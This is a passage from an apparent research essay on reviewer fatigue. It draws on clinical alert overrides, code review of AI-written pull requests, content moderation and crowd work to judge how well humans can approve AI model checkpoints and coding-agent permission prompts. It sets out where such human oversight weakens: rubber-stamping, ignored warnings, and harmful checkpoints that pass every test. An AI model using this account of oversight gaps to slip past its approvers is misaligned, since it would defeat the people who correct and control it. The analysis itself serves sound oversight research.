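Still, the pattern of overrides is worrying. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, so severity made almost no difference. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similar override rates for different types of alert are a sign of fatigue, because people who read the alerts would presumably treat them differently. The similar rates could also mean that alerts about severe reactions were wrong as often as the rest. But physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it. The most common recorded reason, that the prescriber had noted the interaction and would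 take precautions, is therefore weak evidence that anyone took precautions. In a survey described in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

Somebody has to judge overrides case by case to find out how many are mistakes. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of more than 157,000 alerts shown to outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. The clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and the researchers considered 53% of those overrides appropriate. This suggests that the clinicians inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all the alerts. They could therefore have wrongly overridden a larger share of their alerts than the prescribers in Alabama did, even though they overrode far fewer overall.

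Few researchers report this kind of judgement. Ray and colleagues looked for measures of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review defined a measure, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This definition is sensible, but almost none of the hospital evidence meets it. Most of the evidence shows how often clinicians dismiss alerts, and little of it shows how often they miss something important.

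### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Clinicians might ignore alerts because they have too many to sort through at once (cognitive overload), in which case those with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. Or repeated exposure to an alert may have dulled their response to it (desensitization), in which case a new alert should work best at first and then steadily lose its effect. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested these explanations against each other.

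Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The reminders recommended care including vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders.

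Clinicians' workload, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders. But their acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms (for example, 14% instead of 20%) for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders already shown to the same clinician for the same patient in the same year. More than a quarter of reminders were repeats. When clinicians had overridden the original reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats.

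Taken at face value, the 30% figure implies that adding reminders can reduce the number a clinician accepts. If the chance of accepting each of *n* reminders is proportional to 0.7ⁿ, the total number accepted is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ. This is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three and 0.96 for four, so a fourth reminder would lower the total. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

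But the study only shows an association. It compares clinicians who differed in other ways, and nobody assigned them more or fewer reminders. Very sick patients may trigger more reminders and also leave less time to deal with them. Ignoring reminders could also cause repeats, because an ignored reminder may well appear again at the next visit. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 91% higher for each additional drug alert they received per visit, which fits the overload explanation badly. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they didn't measure, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this. They also couldn't check which overrides were mistakes.

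The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. An acceptance rate of 0.3% can hardly fall any further, however many alerts a clinician gets (a floor effect). The estimated effect of repeats was at least as large as for reminders, but the data were too limited to rule out chance. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, perhaps because they have less training in pharmacology, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

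Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization, but they could test it on only six new reminders. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and late in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. The clinicians had also been receiving thousands of other reminders a year, so they may have learned to skim reminders before the new ones arrived. In that case, responses to the new ones would show little further decline.

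Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35%, or by 2.7% per period. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* gives the period as two weeks, which fits much better than the one week given by Ancker and colleagues. A weekly fall of 2.7% would have left the response rate below 20% by the end. Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert. Some physicians may have kept answering the alert after they had mostly stopped acting on it, or they may have run out of suitable patients.

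A later and much larger study helps reconcile these results. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed a single depression alert through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and physicians did not have to respond to it. From September 2017 to January 2019, the monthly response rate held steady at 50–60% of visits. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then fell gradually over many months.

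Physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts of any kind (apart from medication alerts) in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding to the depression alert than those who had seen fewer than 125. The result was much the same when Murad and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between physicians, so it isn't just that some physicians both see more alerts and ignore more of them. Something else that changed over the same months could still have contributed. Responses to the depression alert held up for well over a year and declined after other alerts multiplied, so repeated exposure to that alert doesn't explain the decline by itself. This suggests that people can become less responsive to alerts in general, and that the effect may take months to appear.

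However, physicians who had seen between 125 and 333 alerts were slightly more likely to respond than those who had seen fewer, and the odds fell only above that range. This may be one reason why a 2006 review and a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues, both cited by Ancker and colleagues, found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Another possible reason is that comparisons between hospitals mix good alerts with bad ones. Perhaps the most relevant result is from a small study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, which Ancker and colleagues also cite. Experts identified the inappropriate overrides, and the only factor linked to them was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

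The evidence that too many alerts at once, or over a few months, cause trouble is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single alert loses its effect over time. Individual doctors describe both problems. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some found it exhausting to work out what alerts meant. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading further, and these doctors often did not feel fatigued. Asking reviewers whether they are tired may therefore not reveal that they have stopped reading. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to go back to clicking through alerts.

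### From patients to checkpoints

Someone approving model updates would probably face the same low yield, but the volume is harder to compare. At one checkpoint every five hours, an approver would see about 430 in 90 days. In Murad's study, physicians who had seen that many alerts were already responding less. But a checkpoint is more like a patient's visit than a single alert, because each one comes with a screen of test results. If the comparison holds, the number of warnings on that screen matters as well as the number of checkpoints. Adding a new test after every incident could then lead an approver to take each warning less seriously.

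Ignoring repeated warnings could do more harm in model review than in patient care. A doctor who overrides the same allergy alert for the tenth time may have good evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, and can usually ignore the repetition. But an approver who sees a tenth small drop in the same test score needs to notice the repetition, because the ten drops may have added up.

The nurses' quick response to critical alarms is encouraging, but they knew the patient, could often look through a window, and had another chance to respond if an alarm kept going. An approver has nothing comparable to observe, and a harmful checkpoint may pass every test and set off no warning. Approvers do have more time, because a checkpoint can wait for hours if the company is willing to delay training, whereas a nurse may have only seconds to act.

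Medication alerts also differ from model updates in who made the original decision. A doctor who overrides an alert rejects a machine's advice in favour of a prescription that a trained person chose. Even if the doctor doesn't read the alert, the patient still benefits from that person's judgement. An approver who rubber-stamps a checkpoint accepts a change produced by an automated training process, and there may be no earlier human decision about that particular change to rely on.

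## What does code review show?

Of the jobs that researchers have studied, code review is the closest to approving model updates. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase, usually as a pull request, which shows the old and new versions of each changed file. Automated tests run, and another programmer reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, somebody merges it into the main code. An approval gate for model updates follows the same process, with a checkpoint in place of the code. The reviewer judges finished work, unlike someone who approves an AI agent's individual commands while it is still working.

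Code review is probably the easier job, though, because the reviewer can read the change itself and ask the author what a line is for. Defects are also common. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which describes a study that ended in 2006, gives 50 defects per 1,000 lines as a typical minimum for new code. At that rate, a 200-line change would contain about ten, most of them presumably minor, so a reviewer who looks closely will nearly always find something. Low prevalence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason code reviewers miss bugs, except perhaps for unusual kinds of bug.

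### Size and speed

That study took place at Cisco, where 50 developers working on conferencing software reviewed every change for ten months. They used a review tool made by SmartBear, which also analysed the resulting 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, and fewer when they read quickly. SmartBear recommended reviewing 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, and no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suspected that anyone who got through more than 1,000 lines an hour wasn't looking at the code at all.

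These figures look more precise than the evidence justifies. SmartBear was selling the tool, and the article leaves out the statistical methods. Mike Conley notes in a blog post on the study that the tool's defect records were not fully reliable, so the analysts counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect. Some reviewers also spent far longer than others on the same code. The reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so either a few were enormous or the developers routinely exceeded the limit SmartBear drew from their work. SmartBear's advice to stop after an hour comes partly from dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, though the company says other studies support it.

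A more basic problem is that the number of defects a reviewer finds depends on how many there are, and long changes may contain a lot of routine code with few defects. SmartBear interpreted low defect counts in two opposite ways. For long changes, it took them as a sign of poor reviewing. In the 15% of reviews where the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, reviewers also found hardly any defects, but SmartBear concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It also considered whether the notes had lulled reviewers into merely confirming them. A check of 300 such reviews found many cases where reviewers disputed the notes or looked beyond them, which is reassuring but doesn't show what they missed. The same doubt would arise with model updates, since an approver would probably start from a summary written by a colleague or another model.

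Engineers tolerate much larger reviews. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 75 engineers, and the median size limit they gave for an acceptable review was 800 lines. Companies typically expect a first response within about 24 hours. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, four more checkpoints could be ready before a reviewer who took that long responded to the first.

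Long changes may be hard to review partly because working memory is limited. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues (2019) that linked working memory to finding "delocalized" defects, which a reviewer can see only by connecting separate pieces of code. The link was weak for other defects. A fault that builds up slowly over several checkpoints would be an extreme case of a delocalized defect.

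### The last file in the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position in the list affects which bugs reviewers find. They asked 106 developers to review five short files without telling them that two contained bugs. One bug denied some eligible customers a 10% discount, and the other doubled the shipping cost to the UK. Some developers saw the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

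In total, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found the discount bug when it was in the first file, but only 18 of 50 (36%) found it when it was in the last. For the shipping bug, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The change they reviewed was at most 315 lines long, which is within SmartBear's upper limit.

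About half the developers missed each bug, and 28% missed both. They were probably more diligent than average, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't finish, or who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Afterwards, about three quarters said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Developers seem readier to see the danger in general. Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026). Of these, 58% said that alphabetical order makes them switch context more and adds to review fatigue, and 64% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs.

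In real projects, the effect on bugs looks much smaller. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position, and the correlation between position and bugs was only about 0.02. The measure is crude because the bug may have existed long before the review. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, so their size may explain part of the difference.

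Pull request size had a clearer effect on how reviewers spread their attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that holds across the range, a file in a 20-file pull request has about a fifth of the odds of one in a two-file pull request. Files that turned out to be buggy had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, probably because reviewers comment more on difficult files, which are also more likely to need fixing. So a company would learn little about what its approvers catch by measuring how much they write.

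An approver who scrolls through a long list of test results might pay less attention to those at the bottom, as the developers did with files. The effect could be weaker because a test result takes seconds to read rather than minutes, but nobody has tested this.

### When AI writes the change

Coding agents have greatly increased the number of changes that need review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* points out that one developer can now start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. AI also does some of the reviewing, and more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

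*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only AI had reviewed 59% of the rest. A person had visibly taken part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

This sounds like a collapse of human review, but it may say more about which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from the same repositories:

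| Who reviewed the pull request | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as far as the record shows | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |

The AI-written pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often than the human-written ones, and the share with some human participation was almost the same, at 30% and 31%. But people reviewed without AI in only 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. When AI had written the code, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2% when a person had written it. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that a test failed.

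These figures are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. Duma and colleagues counted an approval without a comment as no review, but counted a comment that said only "looks good to me" as a human review. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, also compared pull requests from the same repositories and found a much larger gap. Among merged pull requests that people submitted with an agent's help, 79% had received no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of those written without an agent. For contributors who owned none of the project's existing code, AI-assisted changes took about four hours on average to be merged, while changes written without AI took 3.7 days. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy tasks, which would justify some of the haste.

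Fewer than 2% of merged pull requests from an agent's own account lacked human feedback. This low figure may result from the counting method, because Gao and colleagues ignored comments by whoever opened the pull request. The person who assigned the task therefore counted as an outside reviewer if the agent opened the pull request, but not if they opened it themselves. The two studies also disagree about ordinary human-written pull requests: Duma and colleagues found human participation in 31% of them, and Gao and colleagues in roughly 80%. The percentages seem to depend on how researchers choose and count pull requests, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

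*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures the share of pull requests that someone other than the author formally reviewed in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among people who run fleets of agents, this share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI-written pull requests had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. The number of changes one person produces may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote them, which is a concern for a process that produces several checkpoints a day. Companies may review their internal code differently.

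### More discussion and less trust

When people discuss AI-written code, they seem to discuss it at greater length. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This is compatible with the evidence of thinner review, because changes that drew no comments weren't counted. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues also identified the author by the account that opened the pull request, so AI-generated code that a person submitted under their own name counted as human-written. Reviewers may also have used some of the extra rounds to tell the agent what to do next.

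Reviews by AI led to less discussion. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment. Projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Many of the rejected suggestions may have been bad, but as with the hospital alerts, an automated check can steadily produce warnings that few people act on. So a pull request that only AI has reviewed may have had no effective review.

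Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Of these, 65% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. When they thought part of a change was probably fine but had no time to verify it, 44% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written change.

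It is doubtful whether they behave this way under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the same survey, in which 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. GitHub cites another 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more repetitive than human code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. Reviewers can distrust AI in general and still approve a particular change that looks tidy. If the same is true of model updates, an approver's stated caution is no substitute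 for measuring which problems they catch.

### The same change, reviewed again

Even careful reviewers often disagree about whether a change is good enough. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test of four maintainers (people who look after a project's code) from three well-known projects. They reviewed patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches included 47 written by humans that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these and rejected about 15 that had once passed review.

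This figure comes from 47 patches, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The setting was also artificial. The maintainers could not run the usual automated tests, though METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. The patches were old, and standards may have changed since. Most of the disagreement concerned details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the patches as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable.

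Still, these changes were small, averaging about 17 lines, and the reviewers knew the projects well. If the outcome depends this much on who reviews a change and when, a single approval is weak evidence that the change is good, which is one argument for requiring two reviewers. An approver of model updates has less direct evidence and would have even more room for doubt. If an approver rejected a harmless checkpoint, the company could not tell from that one decision whether the approver was careless, unusually strict or inconsistent.

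The maintainers also showed that attentive human review can catch problems that automated tests miss. They reviewed patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR estimated that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of these patches had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Newer models may do better, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The maintainers had good reason to look closely, since many of the patches were flawed and METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly. An approver who sees almost nothing but harmless checkpoints would have much less reason to look closely.

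## What does content moderation show?

Content moderators decide whether posts, comments and videos break a platform's rules, and they work much faster than programmers who review code. They often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Checkpoint review is much slower, but the comparison is useful because platforms have had years to work out what to do when there is far too much to review carefully, and some of them publish figures on how often their decisions are wrong.

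### From the filter to the queue

Automated filters remove some content without human review. Other items go to a moderator because a filter flagged them or a user complained. Silver's *Hard Questions* describes how this worked at Facebook in 2018. Software sent each report to a team that knew the language or the type of violation. Reviewers worked through a queue of posts one by one and could pass difficult cases to specialists.

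A platform can lengthen or shorten the queue by changing how suspicious an item must look before the filter sends it to a person. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association, explains that platforms often want a large share of reviewed items to end in removal or some other action, because this suggests reviewers are using their time well. Violations should therefore be much more common in the queue than on the platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, so a moderator who looked at random posts would hardly ever find any.

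At an approval gate, the filter has the opposite effect, because the person sees only checkpoints that have passed the tests. A company could copy the platforms and send people only the doubtful checkpoints, but then nobody would review the rest.

Moderators and companies disagree about how much pressure moderators face to work quickly. For the New York University report *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) interviewed Christopher Gray, who began moderating Facebook content in Dublin in 2017. Gray said his team leaders expected 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift, and that he got through 1,000 when the queue backed up. Facebook denied that its contractors enforced quotas.

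The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes a stricter regime in Colombia. A moderator identified as Álvaro had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. After breaks he had seven hours to work, or 28 seconds per video for watching, deciding and everything else. He once managed only 700 and received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance". Such a notice ruled out that month's bonus. The bonus also depended on accuracy, so he had some reason not to click through at random. TikTok and the contractor that employed him did not respond to the detailed allegations.

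### How often are they wrong?

Barrett estimated that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. He multiplied the three million items that users and AI systems flagged each day by an error rate of 10%, which came from Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases". The estimate gives a fair idea of the scale but not much more, because it assumes that a person reviewed every flagged item and that the error rate had not changed by 2020. It also counts a deleted joke and a missed death threat equally.

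Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now publishes a narrower figure. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people relabel a sample of the content it removed, then calculates the share that broke the rules. By the end of the first half of 2026, this share was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 12 was a mistake. The figure covers removals by software as well as by people. It leaves out content that Meta should have removed but didn't, so it can't show the hit rate. Even an average over removals can mislead, because Facebook removes far more spam than incitement to violence. Meta therefore estimates wrongful removals separately for each type of violation before adding them up, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025).

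The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). For the previous half-year, TikTok said that checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct (Social Media Today, 2026). If that rate still held, software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave a higher figure of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but that figure covered its "moderation systems" as a whole, so accuracy may not have dropped.

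TikTok cut its moderators for the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. These figures don't measure how accurate the remaining moderators are.

Appeals are a poor guide to accuracy. Independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. But people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, and few people file disputes at all. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026).

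### Who checks the moderators?

According to Silver, Facebook audited a sample of its reviewers' decisions every week and audited the auditors too. Barrett reports that the company generally wanted each site to reach 98% accuracy. Moderators had to pick the reason for a decision from a long list, and a wrong reason counted as an error. Gray and another Dublin moderator said they lost their jobs when their scores fell to the mid-90s.

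A 98% target is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's admission that more than one decision in 10 was wrong. Perhaps few sites met the target, or the audits measured something different. Moderators could also dispute their scores, and one in Florida estimated that he got two thirds of his errors overturned. In some cases nobody could be sure of the right answer. Gray lost a point for deleting a picture of a baby he believed was dead, because the auditor thought there was too little evidence of death.

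Meta's own measurements also depend on its human labellers. The company sometimes has two people label the same item and asks a third to settle any disagreement. In late 2025, its estimate of how common nudity was on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

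An auditor checking the work of someone who approves model updates would face the same difficulty, and would not have the detailed written rules that moderators follow. The auditor would need an independent way to tell whether a checkpoint was harmful, and that might become clear only weeks later. A target for overall accuracy would also do more harm than good. If 1% of checkpoints were harmful, an approver who rubber-stamped everything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than Facebook's 98%. TSPA describes a better practice of counting harmful items left up separately from harmless items taken down. It suggests that a platform may reasonably accept several wrongful removals to avoid one miss when people are in immediate physical danger.

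### Does accuracy fall over a shift?

Direct evidence on fatigue among content moderators is scarce. Very few published studies seem to compare professional moderators' accuracy in the first and last hours of a shift. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how people label hate speech, suggests that fatigue may have affected its results but did not test for it.

Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language content for Facebook in Dublin, told Barrett that quality fell as his daily target rose from between 60 and 80 items to 350. Under such pressure, he said, moderators typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. That would fit a shift in criterion towards approval. But this is one person's recollection, and he had also lost daily contact with the Facebook employees who knew his subject.

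Distress may affect judgement as well. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found probable post-traumatic stress disorder in about 26% of the moderators surveyed, though it measured health rather than the quality of decisions. A TikTok moderator in Colombia told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that she coped with videos of people eating live animals by covering her screen and waiting for 10 seconds to pass, so she can't have examined those videos properly. Making the material less unpleasant does not necessarily help. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged 100 comments, and softening the offensive language did not reduce their fatigue or their accuracy. Most of what an approver of model updates reads would be far less upsetting, so distress is probably a minor concern there.

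### Crowd workers who stayed accurate

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from people who did the same small tasks for weeks or months. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. It compared accuracy at the beginning and end of each worker's time on the job, for workers who had completed at least 100 tasks (five to seven hours of work).

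| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4. A few workers started to cut corners, with about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions using phrases so general that they fit almost any picture. These phrases were still true, so they didn't lower the accuracy figures.

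Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether people work only as carefully as they have to. They hid questions with known answers in a checking task, randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a pass mark of 96% or 70%, and let some of them see their scores. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, and neither the pass mark nor seeing the score made a significant difference. Workers who fell below their pass mark tended to leave, including 200 of the 267 who had the 96% mark and could see their scores.

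The freedom to stop probably explains much of this stability. Hata and colleagues suspect that tired workers took a break or quit, and contrast this with US Air Force research in which performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. A crowd worker quoted in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) would "just keep going" on other tasks, but walked away from the computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech. Self-selection also matters. Workers needed a good record to start, and fewer than 10% of those in the experiment reached the 50th task. Each task took only about four minutes.

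The checkers' steady score is also weaker evidence of careful checking than it seems. Hata and colleagues counted a checker as accurate when they agreed with the majority of three workers, and the majority accepted about 88% of the questions and answers. Someone who marked everything as correct without looking would therefore have scored about 88%, the same as the checkers. They probably weren't all doing this, since the workers in the experiment did well on the questions with known answers, but those questions were easy. One paired the words "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The study is good evidence that people can keep noticing obvious and fairly common errors for a long time, but it provides little evidence about subtle errors that turn up once in 100 items.

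A company could give people who approve updates only some of the same conditions. Breaks would be easy to arrange with five hours between checkpoints, but reviewers couldn't all stop when they felt like it, because somebody has to review the next checkpoint when it arrives. Few people know a model well enough to review it, so a company could hardly do without three quarters of them. The work is also less suited to four-minute tasks, since a reviewer may have to connect test results with sample answers and earlier versions. Hata and colleagues could predict a worker's later accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points, on average, from the worker's first five tasks. Choosing approvers this way would not work, because if 1% of checkpoints are harmful, there is a 95% chance that the first five are all harmless.

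### Suggestions that nobody looks at

Some moderators now get suggestions from AI. According to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators, and all but one said the tools made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time. "We don't even look at them," she said. Another moderator, who screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video, the system flagged a car's low fuel gauge instead of its speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. He corrects such errors, which takes time away from more urgent problems.

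Thirteen people who fear for their jobs are not a representative sample, and the tools may have improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that in one test new language models beat both its existing software and human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more of the repetitive reviewing, RTÉ reported. Still, if the suggestions were as bad as Kadenova says, she had good reason to ignore them. But she also ignored the one in five that was right, and some of those may have pointed to things she would otherwise have missed.

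People can therefore stop checking a machine's output against the evidence both when it is nearly always right, as in automation bias, and when it is mostly wrong. The second case would be worse at an approval gate than in moderation, because an approver who has learned to ignore the test results has little else to look at, whereas Kadenova can ignore the suggestion and still watch the video.

### Living with a known error rate

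Large platforms set targets, check samples and hear appeals, but accept that a great many decisions will still be wrong. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that one error in 100 would still mean a very large number of mistakes. Mistakes are easier to accept when most are small and reversible. A platform can restore a post it wrongly deleted, and a harmful post it misses mainly affects the people who see it, although some spread widely before anyone reviews them again.

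Mistakes in reviewing a continually learning model's stored memories are also mostly small and reversible, so a company could reasonably let software review most memories and have people check a sample to measure the error rate.

Any wrong approval of new weights could affect every user. If approvers were wrong one time in 10, a company on a five-hour cycle would make about three wrong decisions a week. Auditing would also be much slower than in content moderation. A moderator makes thousands of decisions a week, so auditors can soon judge their accuracy from a sample. An approver would make about 34 and, if 1% of checkpoints were harmful, would see a harmful one only about once every three weeks. Even if the company audited every decision, it could take years to learn whether the approver catches most harmful checkpoints.

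## How well do people check AI agents that keep asking for permission?

Published figures on how accurately people supervise coding agents over a session show that their accuracy is poor even early on. Hardly any such figures exist for moderators over a shift.

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a session can run to hundreds of steps, and the agent can usually delete or send anything its user could. A permission prompt is a small approval gate that interrupts this loop, shows the user the proposed action, and waits for them to approve or reject it.

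Products differ in how often they ask. Three of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared asked before changing a file in the user's project. Anthropic's Claude Code was among the more cautious. By default, it used to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The usual alternative is to let another AI model approve actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

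### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In "auto mode", a classifier (a second AI model) judges risky actions before they run, and most permission prompts no longer appear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

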